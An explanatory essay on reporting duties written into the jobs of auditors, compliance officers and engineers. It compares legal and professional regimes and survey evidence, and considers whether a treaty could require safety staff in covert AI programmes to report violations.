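# Role-prescribed reporting duties of auditors, compliance officers and engineers, and their possible use for AI safety staff under a treaty

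## What it means for reporting to be part of a job

Role-prescribed reporting is the reporting of wrongdoing by people whose job includes finding it or passing on information about it. Suppose a company pays a false invoice for goods that never arrived. An internal auditor, an employee who checks the company's accounts and controls, finds the invoice in a sample of payments and reports it to the audit committee, the directors who oversee that work. A warehouse worker who knows the goods never arrived sees the same invoice on a desk and writes to the same committee. Both report the same fact, but only the auditor would have failed at the job by keeping silent, because the worker wasn't hired to look at invoices.

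An auditor who reports as part of the job is a role reporter, while a worker who reports even though it is not part of the job is a non-role reporter. *Whistleblowing in the Australian Public Sector* (Brown, 2008) uses these terms to sort the answers of 7,663 public servants in 118 agencies.

A duty to report comes from a law, a contract or a professional code. It can bind people whose work has nothing to do with oversight. If the warehouse worker's contract requires all staff to report suspected fraud, the worker has a duty to report but is still a non-role reporter.

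Both people in the example used an internal channel, a route inside the organisation such as a manager, an audit committee or a hotline. An external channel leads to an outside body, such as a regulator or the international organisation that checks whether states comply with a treaty. Few reports go outside the organisation. Among the non-role reporters in Brown's survey who raised matters of public interest, 97% went first to someone inside their own agency, and fewer than 10% involved an outside body at any stage.

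A reprisal is harm that others do to a person for having reported, from ostracism to dismissal or prosecution. The forms Brown found most often were intimidation, harassment, heavy scrutiny of work, ostracism, and unsafe or humiliating tasks. Very few of the reprisals would have supported a criminal charge. People whose job is to report can still face reprisals. Near and Miceli (1985), in *Organizational Dissidence*, cite an auditor at the US Defense Department who reported that a contractor was overcharging for aircraft parts, and who said that the department then transferred him against his will. This is one man's allegation, but his employer paid him to make this kind of report.

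### Job, code and law

People who say that someone "has to report" may have any of three obligations in mind, and these come from different places.

Reporting can be part of a job because the job consists of oversight. Brown (2019), in *Clean as a whistle*, calls people in such jobs governance professionals, meaning employees whose main work is audit, compliance, risk, fraud control, integrity, human resources or something similar. They made up 2,897 of the 17,778 people in the survey of Australian and New Zealand organisations. The employer creates the obligation by writing the job description, and it lapses when the person moves to another post. It can also be narrower than outsiders assume. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors, the profession's body in Britain, holds that management, not internal audit, is responsible for directly detecting or preventing corruption. Auditors still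 come across sensitive information about fraud, waste or danger to the public, and the institute expects them to take it to senior management and, failing that, to the board or its audit committee.

A professional code, by contrast, applies to its members even when they change jobs. ICAEW, the institute of chartered accountants in England and Wales, says in *Why whistleblowing is a requirement* (2025) that its members must report breaches of certain laws to management when they come across them, whether they work in an accounting practice or an ordinary business. APESB, the board that sets ethical standards for accountants in Australia, says in *Whistleblowing & Confidentiality* (2021) that accountants have no obligation to blow the whistle, apart from a provision on breaches of law that applies "in extremely limited circumstances", and APESB (2026) kept the sentence in a draft revision.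 Both bodies are discussing code provisions of the same name, on non-compliance with laws and regulations, and much of the conflict seems to come from their different uses of the word "whistleblowing". ICAEW applies it to a report to one's own manager, while APESB is advising people who are thinking of using whistleblower legislation. The two bodies have similar positions on going straight to the authorities, since ICAEW permits that only in exceptional cases.

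Other laws bind everyone in a given position, whatever their job or profession. Brown notes that in most Australian police services, and in agencies that deal with child safety or public health, every member of staff may have to report certain kinds of wrongdoing. A receptionist at a child welfare agency can therefore have a legal duty to report without having any oversight role.

An internal auditor who is also a chartered accountant and works for a police service may have all three of these obligations at once, and they may conflict. Ahmad, Smith and Ismail (2013), in *Internal Whistleblowing Intentions by Internal Auditors*, describe the auditor's position as dual because the employer sets the terms of the work, while the profession makes its own ethical demands on behalf of people outside the company.

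Most people who report wrongdoing do so under some kind of obligation. Of the 4,347 reporters in Brown's 2019 survey, about 24% had reported as part of their role. Another 56% had reported outside their role but believed they had a professional or legal obligation to do so, which included duties in their employment contract. Only 20% had acted under neither, although popular accounts of whistleblowing mostly feature people in this group. The respondents were describing their own sense of duty, and no lawyer checked whether the duty existed. The participating organisations were also unusually interested in the subject.

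The distinction between job, code and law matters when drawing lessons from auditors. Besides a duty to report, an auditor has access to the records, training in what counts as evidence, a reporting line to the board, and colleagues who expect reports. A statute that requires everyone to report creates only the duty. If auditors report more often than other staff, the duty itself may therefore explain little of the difference.

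### Whether a role report is whistleblowing

Researchers have argued for decades over whether an auditor who reports wrongdoing as part of the job is a whistleblower. Most empirical studies use Near and Miceli's definition, in which a whistleblower is a current or former member of an organisation who discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices under the employer's control to someone who may be able to act. The definition doesn't mention motive or whether the person had a choice. Near and Miceli meant it to cover people in oversight roles, and pointed out that auditors and ombudsmen may have an official duty to blow the whistle while colleagues unofficially press them to keep quiet.

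Jubb, in *Whistleblowing* (1999), defends a much narrower reading. He defines whistleblowing as an act of dissent, a public accusation that requires disloyalty to the organisation and that a person freely chooses to make to an outside party. The auditor meets none of these conditions, because the company asked for the information, the committee is inside the company, and telling it what it appointed the auditor to find betrays nobody. Other writers had already made choice part of their definitions. Vinten (1995), in *Whistleblowing Internal Auditors*, collected several, including one by the ethicist John Boatright that speaks of a "voluntary release" of information as a moral protest.

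The narrow view has a practical justification as well as a philosophical one. Legislatures and organisations write whistleblowing laws and policies largely to draw out information that would otherwise stay hidden. An auditor's routine report should arrive without those laws and policies. Brown set role reports aside for roughly this reason, but insisted that they still matter, because if even people who report as part of their job suffer for it, the agency has a serious problem with bad news from any source.

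Other writers count role reports as whistleblowing because of their consequences. A report can stop a false invoice, and threatens the same people, whether or not the sender's job requires it. Near and Miceli suggest that a report to anyone may be threatening enough, because it reveals that somebody knows about the wrongdoing and intends to stop it. Ahmad and colleagues also treat internal auditors' reports as internal whistleblowing, because the job gives auditors both the information and the obligation to pass it on.

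People whose jobs require them to report wrongdoing evidently still have a choice about whether to do so. *Who Blows the Whistle and Why?* (Miceli, Near and Schwenk, 1991) reports a survey of 653 directors of internal auditing who had seen what they took to be wrongdoing. Their job is about as clear an example of an oversight role as exists, yet some did not feel that morality or their role compelled them to report what they had seen, and those directors were less likely to report it.

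Much of the dispute goes away once we specify who receives the report. *Whistleblowing Intentions for Internal Auditors* (2021), an article in an American accounting journal, distinguishes three acts: internal reporting, in which the auditor goes up the chain of command as far as the board; internal whistleblowing; and external whistleblowing. The Chartered Institute of Internal Auditors similarly calls a report to management or the board "normal internal audit activity", but accepts that an auditor may have to consider going to a regulator if management ignores or overrides their concerns. A single invoice can therefore lead an auditor to make a routine report and then, if the people inside the organization refuse to act, to become a whistleblower by anybody's definition.

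The profession has not always supported members who reach that point. In 1988 the Institute of Internal Auditors, the worldwide body, defined whistleblowing as the "unauthorised dissemination" of audit findings to anyone outside the organisation. Vinten objected that this definition did not mention wrongdoing, and that auditors who appeared to be upholding their professional obligations were losing their jobs, after which their own institute implicitly censured them.

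### How the definition changes the count

The number of whistleblowers in Brown's 2008 survey depends heavily on how the term is defined. In the two years before the survey, 2,146 respondents had formally reported the most serious wrongdoing they had seen. The researchers removed likely role reporters, whom they identified from how the person had learned of the matter and who was involved. They also removed cases that lacked the necessary answers, which left 1,497. Removing people who reported only a personal or workplace grievance, such as bullying or unfair dismissal, left 913, or about 12% of all respondents, which Brown offers as an estimate of public-interest whistleblowing. Jubb's requirement of an outside recipient would reduce this to about 90, since just under 10% of those cases ever involved an external body. A strict test of free choice would remove still more, because 58% of everyone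 who reported said that a legal responsibility to do so had weighed heavily in their decision.

So one body of answers yields 2,146 reporters or about 90 whistleblowers, and neither figure is a mistake.

Official statistics depend on definitions in the same way. The Public Interest Disclosures Act 2022 of New South Wales recognises three kinds of disclosure, which DCITHS, a state government department, explains in its *Public Interest Disclosure Policy*. A voluntary disclosure comes from an official who chose to report, a mandatory one from an official who is legally obliged to report or does so as an ordinary part of the job, and a witness disclosure from someone who answers an investigator's request. The NSW Ombudsman's *Dealing with mandatory PIDs* (2023) gives the example of an auditor who makes a mandatory disclosure after finding serious mishandling of government money during an audit,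 and explains that the Act protects people who make mandatory disclosures as well as volunteers. But the Ombudsman's yearly report on how the Act is working, *Oversight of the Public Interest Disclosures Act 2022*, summarises what agencies say about voluntary disclosures, and that summary leaves out disclosures like the auditor's.

The narrow definitions make it harder to learn whether a reporting role leads people to report more, because a study that leaves out role reporters cannot compare them with anyone else. Ahmad and colleagues suspect that these definitions are one reason why so few studies of whistleblowing have looked at internal auditors, who are better placed than almost anyone to see wrongdoing.

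### The treaty question

Suppose states agree by treaty to limit some kind of AI development, and one of them, or a company on its territory, carries on in secret. The covert programme would still employ safety staff, who test AI systems for dangerous behaviour and monitor their use. The treaty could give these employees a formal duty to report violations to the treaty body, which checks whether parties comply. Would this lead to more reports from inside the programme than leaving the decision to each employee's conscience?

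Ordinary role-based reporting is an uncertain guide for AI safety staff under a treaty, because it relies on someone honest at a higher level of the organisation. An auditor can bypass the person who approved a false invoice and report to the audit committee, which has no part in the fraud and every reason to want it stopped. ICAEW makes the same assumption in its professional guidance, which tells an accountant in business to go to the manager first, and to another of the company's reporting mechanisms if the manager seems complicit. In a covert programme, the manager, the manager's superiors and whoever runs the hotline may all answer to the people who decided to break the treaty. In that case, a safety engineer who reports internally only reveals to the violators that one of their engineers objects.

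That leaves the external channel, which the engineer would have to use as a first step rather than a last resort. People rarely do this of their own accord. In Brown's survey, 2.9% of public-interest whistleblowers went to an outside body first. Those were public servants in functioning agencies, and most had a usable internal channel, so the figure is little evidence of what people do without one. A treaty duty would also give the engineer an outside authority that had asked for the information in advance, which the auditors in Vinten's account lacked. It is hard to tell from existing research whether that is enough to make someone report when their employer, and perhaps their government, wants the programme to stay hidden. Much of that research concerns either role reporters with a working internal channel or outside disclosures by people whose jobs never required them to report.

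## What the rules require of auditors, compliance officers and engineers

A reporting duty for AI safety staff would have to specify what triggers it, whom the employee tells first and when the report goes outside the organization. Legislatures and professional bodies have already settled these points for auditors, compliance officers and engineers. Most of their rules require a report to the employer or client first, but they differ considerably in what happens if the employer or client does not act.

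### Auditors of listed companies

Section 10A of the Securities Exchange Act, added in 1995, applies to accounting firms that audit companies with publicly traded securities. These firms are outside auditors, unlike the internal auditor who found the false invoice. Their audits must include procedures designed to detect illegal acts that would directly and materially change the figures in the accounts. The duty to report is broader and begins when a firm, during an audit, becomes aware of information that an illegal act has occurred or may have occurred, whether or not the act seems to affect the accounts. An illegal act is a violation of any law or binding regulation.

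Suppose the false invoice turns out to be one of hundreds, all approved by the finance director. The audit firm first decides whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it could affect the accounts, including through fines and damages. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, the firm must tell the appropriate level of management as soon as practicable and make sure that the audit committee knows. Often the duty ends there. The firm must report directly to the board only if it concludes that the act has a material effect on the accounts, that neither management nor the board has taken timely and appropriate action to remedy it, and that this failure is likely to justify a non-standard audit report or the firm's resignation.

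Once its board receives the audit firm's report, the company has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, and send the firm a copy of the notice. If the firm receives no copy by then, it has one more business day to send its report to the SEC. The firm may resign, but it must still send the report by the same deadline.

The earlier stages have no such deadlines. The audit firm itself judges whether management's response was adequate, and the one-day deadlines apply only if it finds the response inadequate.

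Client confidentiality does not excuse missing these deadlines, because the statute requires the report. The SEC can impose a civil penalty on a firm that wilfully misses them, and on anyone else who caused the breach. Private parties cannot sue the firm over what it wrote in its report to the SEC. Both the duty and the immunity belong to the firm. If a junior auditor finds the invoices and their partner dismisses them as inconsequential, Section 10A neither requires the junior auditor to write to the SEC nor protects their job.

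Congress tried to make reporting to the audit committee worthwhile. Since 2002, the audit committee of a listed company has had to consist of independent directors who take no consulting fees from the company, and it must give employees a confidential, anonymous way to raise concerns about accounting. The section of the law has barely changed since then, and the most recent amendment in the U.S. Code, from 2010, corrected only typographical errors.

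### The accountants' international code

Section 10A does not cover most accountants, but many belong to bodies that have adopted the code of the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA). The code's provisions on non-compliance with laws and regulations (NOCLAR) took effect in mid-2017 after six years of drafting. IESBA's *Post-Implementation Review* (2026) traces them to the scandals at Enron, WorldCom and Parmalat. Regulators had complained that accountants' duty of confidentiality kept them from telling the authorities what they knew, and that auditors who came across illegal acts simply resigned.

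Under IESBA (2025), the duty begins when accountants learn in their professional work of an actual or suspected breach of law by a client or employer. It covers laws that directly affect the accounts and others fundamental to the business, including those on data protection, the environment and public safety. It does not cover clearly inconsequential matters or personal misconduct unrelated to the business.

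The next steps depend on the accountant's position. An auditor must discuss the matter with management, usually at least one level above the people involved, or with the board if management seems to be implicated. The auditor advises them to repair the damage, prevent the breach or tell the authorities, and then assesses what they do. If the response is poor, the auditor must decide whether further action is needed in the public interest and record the reasoning. The decision must take into account how a reasonable and informed outsider would judge it. Senior accountants inside a company, such as finance directors, follow much the same steps. They must also decide whether to tell the company's external auditor, so an employee's concern can reach a firm with its own statutory duties. Junior accountants need only tell a superior who does not appear to be involved.

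NOCLAR does not itself require accountants to report outside their organisation, but it requires them to obey any national law that does. An accountant may disclose a matter to an appropriate authority without breaching the code's confidentiality rule, but a junior accountant in a company may do so only in exceptional circumstances. The accountant should weigh how serious the harm is, whether any authority can investigate and act, whether the law gives robust protection from liability and retaliation, and whether anyone faces physical danger. In England and Wales, ICAEW's *Guidance on NOCLAR* (2025) adds that a disclosure must either meet a public interest test or fulfil a legal obligation.

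These factors make the case for disclosure weakest where reporters face the most risk. The code also prohibits any disclosure that would break the law. If a government classified a covert AI programme and made revealing it a crime, NOCLAR would not permit the programme's accountants to tell a treaty body about it unless domestic law contained an exception.

An accountant who has reason to expect an imminent breach that would cause substantial harm may skip the internal steps and go to an authority immediately, after considering whether to speak to management first. Resigning is not a substitute for other action, although IESBA accepts that in some countries it may be the only course available. A client can't easily hide a problem by changing auditors because, unless the law forbids it, an auditor who has withdrawn must give the relevant facts to a proposed successor who asks for them, even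 if the client refuses permission.

Professional bodies enforce the rules. Buttery (2026), in *ICAS responds to IESBA post implementation review survey on the NOCLAR provisions*, describes how this works at the Scottish institute of chartered accountants (ICAS), where she is head of ethics. ICAS looks into a member's conduct if someone tells it of a breach of the code, while public authorities investigate the underlying offence. ICAS has no figures on how many members have blown the whistle under NOCLAR and has not researched whether the provisions work. Protection from reprisal comes from national law. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 covers workers who report in the public interest, but Buttery notes that it is widely seen as out of date. She also notes that some jurisdictions have not adopted NOCLAR.

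IESBA (2026) is reviewing these provisions. It opened a survey in April and is due to consider the responses in December 2026, so it has not yet decided on any changes. Parallel sections for people who check companies' sustainability reports take effect in December 2026, along with conforming amendments to the existing text, according to IFAC's *IESBA Post-Implementation Review (PIR) Survey* (2026). In England and Wales, a new ICAEW (2026) code based on the international text of October 2025 has applied since 1 July 2026.

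### Internal auditors who go outside

The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) has changed its rules since it defined whistleblowing in 1988. Its current standards require an auditor who identifies a violation of law to report it to people or bodies with the authority to act. The IIA's *Ethics and Professionalism Acknowledgement* reproduces these standards for auditors to sign. The institute's earlier code of ethics referred only to making the disclosures that the law and the profession expected. *Standards Update Mapping old to new*, a clause-by-clause comparison, notes that the new wording makes the duty to report illegal behaviour explicit.

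The new duty requires auditors to report only to recipients "as specified in laws, regulations, and applicable policies and procedures", so other rules determine who those recipients are. If a statute names a regulator, the auditor can report to it. If the only relevant rule is a company policy that names the audit committee, the standard adds no other recipient. Similarly, the confidentiality rule bars auditors from disclosing confidential information to unauthorised parties unless they have a legal or professional responsibility to do so.

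When management or the board overrides an internal auditor's concern, British guidance leaves the auditor to decide whether to go outside the chain of command. The Chartered IIA's *Internal audit and whistleblowing* describes this as a professional decision about the auditor's obligations to the employer. The Chartered IIA also expects the auditor to have substantial, credible evidence first. An auditor who reports a concern to the board and stays silent after the board rejects it appears to breach neither the guidance nor the standard, unless a law requires an outside report.

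### Compliance officers and suspicious transactions

Banks have a duty to report to the state much sooner. This duty comes from the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. In its recommendations (FATF, 2012, revised up to 2025), Recommendation 20 covers suspicious-transaction reports and Recommendation 21 covers tipping-off and confidentiality.

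The Commonwealth Secretariat quotes an older version of the reporting rule, under which financial institutions that suspect that funds stem from criminal activity should have to report promptly to the competent authorities. They don't have to establish that a crime took place. Buttery notes that no minimum threshold applies in Britain either.

In a typical bank, a clerk who notices an odd series of transfers tells the compliance officer, who examines them and decides whether to file a report with the national agency that collects such reports. Nobody tells the customer. *Tipping-Off*, a training course, quotes the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) rule that the law must prohibit institutions and their directors, officers and employees from revealing that they are filing or have filed a report. Revealing this is known as tipping off, and it is a crime in Britain.

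This reverses the order in the accountants' code, where talking to the client comes first. Where the two conflict, IESBA tells accountants to obey any legal ban on alerting the party concerned. The same accountant might therefore have to confront a client's managers about a pollution offence but say nothing to them about money laundering.

FATF's standards also remove legal obstacles to reporting. Under Recommendation 9, set out in a FATF text reprinted by the Norwegian government, countries should ensure that financial secrecy laws do not inhibit the other recommendations. Countries must also protect institutions and their staff from civil and criminal liability if filing a report breaches a contractual restriction on disclosure, according to *Recommendation 21*, an article in the St Lucian newspaper The Voice. The Commonwealth Secretariat adds that the report must be made in good faith.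 The immunity covers only legal liability, so a bank does not breach it by passing over a compliance officer for promotion because of a report.

FATF addresses its recommendations to governments, which have to turn them into national law and set the penalties for failing to report. The Commonwealth Secretariat wrote that almost all FATF members had by then made reporting mandatory, but that the extent and form of the obligation varied by country.

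The money-laundering rules look like a promising model for a treaty, since the report goes promptly to an outside authority, on mere suspicion, and nobody may warn the suspect. But the suspect is normally a customer, and the bank has its own legal duty to report and may face penalties if it doesn't, so the compliance officer and the employer normally share an interest in reporting. If the bank's own directors are laundering the money, a clerk who follows the usual procedure may be reporting to someone who answers to those directors.

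### Awards for compliance staff and the 120-day rule

Since 2010, the SEC has paid awards to people whose original information leads to successful enforcement. When it drafted the rules, the SEC (2010) worried that the money would tempt lawyers, independent auditors and compliance staff to seek awards for information they had obtained through their jobs. It proposed to exclude them unless the company involved acted in bad faith or failed to pass the information to the SEC within a reasonable time.

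Under the rule now in force, eCFR's *§ 240.21F-4 Other definitions*, a whistleblower award requires information from the person's independent knowledge or analysis. The SEC does not count information as independent if the person's principal duties are compliance or internal audit, or if the person worked for a firm hired to perform those functions. Similar exclusions cover directors and officers who learned of a violation through the company's own compliance procedures, and staff of accounting firms who learned of a client's violation during work that the securities laws require.

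Compliance and audit staff can still receive an award in any of these circumstances:

- They have a reasonable basis to believe that telling the SEC is necessary to prevent conduct likely to cause substantial financial injury to the company or its investors.
- They have a reasonable basis to believe that the company is acting in a way that will impede an investigation.
- At least 120 days have passed since they gave the information to the audit committee, the chief legal officer, the chief compliance officer or their own supervisor. If circumstances indicate that one of these already knew, the 120 days run from when the employee learned of the matter.

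A compliance officer who discovers false sales figures on 1 March and tells the chief compliance officer that day can therefore qualify from 29 June. The period gives the company time to investigate and come forward itself.

Under a separate provision, anyone who reports inside the company and then sends the same information to the SEC within 120 days keeps the date of the internal report, which matters if someone else goes to the SEC in the meantime. The law firm Cooley's *Final Whistleblower Rules* records that the SEC lengthened this period from 90 days when it finalised the rules. An ordinary employee should therefore write to the SEC by day 120, but a compliance officer who relies on the waiting period can't qualify before day 120, so the two provisions overlap only on that day if read literally.

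The 120-day waiting period applies to awards, and compliance officers may write to the SEC at any time. Under the SEC rule on whistleblower status, a person becomes a whistleblower by giving the SEC written information about a possible violation. Cooley concludes that someone who reports only internally would presumably lack the rules' protection against retaliation. A compliance officer who waits 120 days to qualify for an award may therefore lack that protection in the meantime, although other laws may help.

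A legal duty to report can also rule out an award. The SEC pays only for voluntary submissions, and it does not treat a submission as voluntary if the person already had a legal duty to report the information to it. Treaty drafters who wanted to give safety staff both a duty and a reward would have to depart from this rule.

### Engineers and public safety

The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE), the main US body for licensed engineers, puts public safety before loyalty to the employer. If someone overrules an engineer's judgment in circumstances that endanger life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and "such other authority as may be appropriate". Another clause forbids engineers to reveal facts without the employer's or client's consent, except where the law or the code authorises or requires it. The duty to notify is therefore an exception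 to confidentiality, at least as far as the profession is concerned.

EZ-pdh's *Ethics for Professional Engineers* quotes a related clause. If an employer or client insists that engineers complete, sign or seal plans that don't meet engineering standards, the engineers must refuse, notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

The reporting clause names no authority and sets no deadline. NSPE's ethics board reads it as requiring the engineer to tell the employer before the outside authority, though the wording could be read as requiring the engineer to tell both together. In a case about a hospital, the board advised that, depending on the facts, an engineer may have to exhaust the available internal mechanisms before reporting to an appropriate authority. Older wording, which the Online Ethics Center preserves in an early case, was broader in one respect. It required the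 engineer to notify the proper authority of any observed conditions that endangered public safety and health, even if no one had overruled the engineer.

Another case shows the limits of the code's power. An engineer rejected a product shipment as unsafe, but a supervisor, also a professional engineer, overruled the decision. When the engineer went to senior management, the supervisor fired the engineer for insubordination. The engineer then reported the danger to a federal agency. The NSPE board had to consider whether it was ethical for the engineer to contact the agency and for the supervisor to fire the engineer.

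The board could consider the firing only because the supervisor was also an engineer. The code would not have applied to a finance manager who had done the same, and it does not apply to the company. Even a finding against the supervisor would not have restored the engineer's job, since NSPE's *Board of Ethical Review Cases* says that the board's opinions are not legal advice.

A professional body can discipline a member who stays silent, and it can decline to treat a justified disclosure as a breach of confidence. It can also give members a rule to cite when they refuse to sign. But it can't stop an employer from dismissing a member or suing over a confidentiality agreement unless the law gives the code legal force. A code that binds only the employee therefore penalizes silence but does little to protect people who report. Section 10A avoids part of this problem by also binding the company,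 which must notify the SEC within a day of receiving the auditor's report.

### A statutory duty for buildings in England

English building law puts the duty to report on the people in charge of a project or building. The duty covers higher-risk buildings, which the government guide *Operating a mandatory occurrence reporting system* defines as buildings of at least seven storeys or 18 metres that contain two or more homes, a hospital or a care home. *Submitting mandatory occurrence notices and reports* explains that these people must report risks of structural failure or the spread of fire, as well as actual incidents. Under *Submit a mandatory occurrence notice and report*, the duty applies even if someone fixes the defect immediately, except for certain less dangerous problems that the principal contractor fixes during building work.

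The *Mandatory occurrence reporting factsheet* divides the scheme into two duties. Those in charge must run a system through which people on the site or in the building can report to them, and they must then report to the Building Safety Regulator. During design and construction, the principal designer and principal contractor have these duties. *The Building (Higher-Risk Buildings Procedures) (England) Regulations 2023* require them to have the system in place before construction begins and to instruct people in how to use it. Once residents move in, the duties pass to the "accountable persons", who are responsible for parts of the building.

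An engineer who finds a cracked column reports it through the site's reporting system, and the principal designer and contractor must notify the regulator. Under the *Building Safety Act 2022*, an accountable person who fails to report without reasonable excuse commits an offence and faces a fine. This has an advantage over a professional code because it places the legal risk of not reporting on the people who control the building. But they also control the reporting system, so if they want to hide the defect, the engineer's report may go no further.

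### Which duties need an honest insider

Section 10A, NOCLAR, the internal audit standards and the engineers' code all assume that internal reporting works, but they differ in what they allow when the people who receive the reports are part of the wrongdoing. Under NOCLAR, an accountant may treat a loss of confidence in the board as a reason to report outside the organisation. Under Section 10A, an audit firm must deliver its conclusions to the directors and give them a business day before it writes to the SEC, even if they are running the fraud. An outside firm can probably give that warning safely because it has its own offices, papers and lawyers, which a safety engineer inside a covert programme would lack.

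A bank reports suspicious transactions directly to an outside authority without consulting the suspect, but the individual clerk usually reports through the bank. The English building scheme also puts an internal system between the engineer on site and the regulator. None of these rules clearly obliges an individual employee to report the employer directly to an outside authority. NOCLAR's provision on imminent breaches comes closest, but it permits direct reporting without requiring it.

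The table compares the duties on six points. It leaves out the SEC's award rule, which sets out who may receive money but does not require anyone to report.

| Duty | Trigger | Told first | When the report goes outside | Secrecy rule | Cost of silence | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 10A (US audit firms) | Information in an audit that an illegal act has or may have occurred | Management and the audit committee | Within two business days of the firm's report to the board | Client confidentiality, which yields to the statute | Civil penalty for wilfully missing the SEC deadlines | Firm's immunity from private lawsuits over its report to the SEC |
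| NOCLAR (accountants) | Actual or suspected breach of law by a client or employer | A superior, management or the board | When the accountant judges it right, or another law requires it | Confidentiality, with an exception for justified disclosure; legal bans still apply | Professional discipline | Whatever national law provides |
| Internal audit standards | A legal violation that the auditor identifies | Normally management or the board | When a law requires it, or by the auditor's own decision | Confidentiality, except for a legal or professional responsibility | Breach of professional standards | Whatever national law provides |
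| Suspicious-transaction reports (banks) | Suspicion that funds come from crime | Usually the bank's compliance officer, never the customer | Promptly | Financial secrecy, which must not block reports; ban on tipping off | Penalties under national law | Immunity from civil and criminal liability for good-faith reports |
| NSPE code (US engineers) | Someone overrules the engineer and so endangers life or property | The employer or client | Usually after internal routes fail | Confidentiality, except where law or the code allows disclosure | Professional discipline | None that binds the employer |
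| Building safety (England) | An incident or risk of structural failure or spread of fire | Those in charge of the project or building | When those in charge notify the regulator, within a set time | Little obstacle, since those in charge report on their own building | A fine for accountable persons | General whistleblower law for workers |

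## Surveys of how often people with reporting roles report

Most evidence on whether people obey a duty to report comes from surveys. Researchers ask employees whether they have seen wrongdoing at work, whether they reported it and to whom, then compare those who reported with those who kept quiet. The answers concern real events, but they depend on memory, honesty and each person's idea of wrongdoing. People with oversight duties seem to report somewhat more often than their colleagues, but it is much harder to tell how much of the difference comes from the duty.

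### Audit directors who kept quiet

Miceli and colleagues surveyed 653 audit directors. All held the same kind of post, so having an oversight role can't explain why some reported wrongdoing and others didn't. Directors were less likely to report if they felt no moral or role-based compulsion to do so, rated their own job performance as below average, or worked for a highly bureaucratic organisation.

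The finding about compulsion matters most for a treaty because it separates holding a role from feeling bound by it. If safety staff are like these directors, a duty that exists only in a contract may have little effect until they see it as part of their work. But the finding might instead reflect later rationalization, since a director who had not reported something would have a motive to decide afterwards that reporting it was never part of the job. A survey that measures feelings and conduct at the same time can't distinguish this from a weak sense of duty that came first.

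The other two results also have more than one possible explanation. Directors who thought poorly of their own work may have doubted their evidence or their ability to survive a dispute. In a bureaucratic organisation, a director may expect a report to achieve nothing or assume that the matter is another department's responsibility.

The sample included only audit directors, so the study can't show whether they report more often than accountants or warehouse workers. That comparison requires a survey of whole workforces.

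### How the Australian survey identified role reporters

Brown surveyed whole workforces. Of the 7,663 public servants who answered, 5,473 had direct evidence of at least one of 38 listed kinds of wrongdoing in the previous two years. Of those, 2,146 (39%) had formally reported the most serious wrongdoing they had seen. Discussing it with family or co-workers did not count as a formal report.

Brown used two other answers to estimate how many of these people had reported as part of their job. Of the reporters, 457 had learned of the matter only because somebody reported it to them in their official capacity, and 376 were managers who named only employees below them as wrongdoers. Brown counted anyone in either group as a probable role reporter. Since 214 people were in both, the total was 457 + 376 − 214 = 619, or 28.8% of all reporters.

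The rule works well for a human resources officer who passes on a complaint of bullying or a team leader who reports a clerk for theft, but badly for an internal auditor who finds a false invoice in a sample of payments. Nobody reported the invoice to the auditor, and the auditor doesn't manage whoever approved it, so the rule classifies the auditor as a non-role reporter.

Cases like this may have been common. Brown also asked whether people's duties included audit, fraud control, corruption prevention or investigation. Among the role reporters, 47% (roughly 290 people) had such duties, as did about a quarter of the much larger non-role group (roughly 380 people). The rule therefore put more than half of the reporters with audit-type duties in the non-role group, though some of them may have reported things unconnected with those duties. Brown accepts that the rule is imperfect.

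The rule also selects managers who report their subordinates. This partly explains why the wrongdoers were at or below the reporter's own level in 86% of role reporters' cases, compared with 45% of non-role reporters' cases. A safety engineer who reported a covert programme would be reporting superiors, which the survey's role reporters seldom did.

Brown's finding on legal duty has a different limitation, which is that it covers only people who reported. Of these, 58% said that a legal responsibility had been very or extremely important in their decision. On a scale from 1 to 4, role reporters gave legal responsibility an average of 3.1 and non-role reporters gave it 2.5. Role reporters gave higher scores to their ethical responsibility (3.4), the seriousness of the wrongdoing and the belief that a report would correct the problem (both 3.2). People who did not report answered a different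 list of reasons, so it is not known how many of them also believed that the law required a report. If 58% of them did, the belief would have made no difference to whether people reported.

Of everyone surveyed, 54% did not know whether any legislation set out their rights and responsibilities in reporting wrongdoing.

### Why a share of reports is not a reporting rate

The 28.8% is a share of reports, so it doesn't show how often people with reporting roles report. A reporting rate is the number of people who reported divided by the number who saw wrongdoing. Calculating it for role holders requires knowing how many of them saw wrongdoing and kept quiet.

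Suppose two agencies each receive 100 reports, 30 of them from people whose job was to report. The agencies look identical on these figures, but they may differ in how many people saw wrongdoing and said nothing, which the table also shows.

| | Role holders who saw wrongdoing | Role holders who reported | Other staff who saw wrongdoing | Other staff who reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency A | 40 | 30 (75%) | 140 | 70 (50%) |
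| Agency B | 120 | 30 (25%) | 140 | 70 (50%) |

In Agency A, role holders report more often than other staff, while in Agency B they report half as often. A researcher who looks only at the 100 reports can't tell the two agencies apart.

The problem is worse if the researcher uses the report itself to decide who has a reporting role. In Agency B, the researcher would then count the 90 role holders who kept quiet as other staff. The role group would include only the 30 people who reported, so its reporting rate would be 100%, and the rate for everyone else would fall to 70 out of 230, or 30%. Role holders would appear to report every time, although in this agency they actually report less often than other staff.

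In Brown's table of reasons for not reporting, 144 of the 3,125 people who saw wrongdoing but stayed silent are listed as having an official reporting role. Brown does not use this figure to calculate a reporting rate, but combining it with the 619 role reporters gives a rate of 619 out of 763, or 81%. The rate for everyone else is 1,497 out of 4,478, or 33%.

There are good reasons to distrust the gap of 48 percentage points, which would otherwise be very strong evidence for the effect of a role. Brown doesn't explain how the survey team identified the 144, and the two-question rule would probably have included more people. About 250 of those who kept quiet said someone had officially reported the matter to them, and about 550 were managers. If the rule had included 400 silent role holders, for example, the reporting rate for role holders would drop to 61%.

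The reasons the 144 gave are also suspicious, because none of them said they had feared reprisal or expected nothing to happen. Among the other silent observers, 24% had feared reprisal from somebody and 38% had expected nothing to happen. About half of the 144 said someone else had already reported the matter, and 28% had dealt with it formally as part of their role. Role holders may really be that different, but it seems at least as likely that the answers helped determine who was put in the group.

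A fairer comparison groups people by facts about their jobs that don't depend on whether they reported. Brown gives the share of people with audit-type duties, and the share of managers, among role reporters, non-role reporters and those who kept quiet. Working back from these shares gives reporting rates of about 51% for observers with audit-type duties and 37% for those without, and about 54% for managers and 36% for non-managers. The two comparisons overlap because many managers also have audit-type duties.

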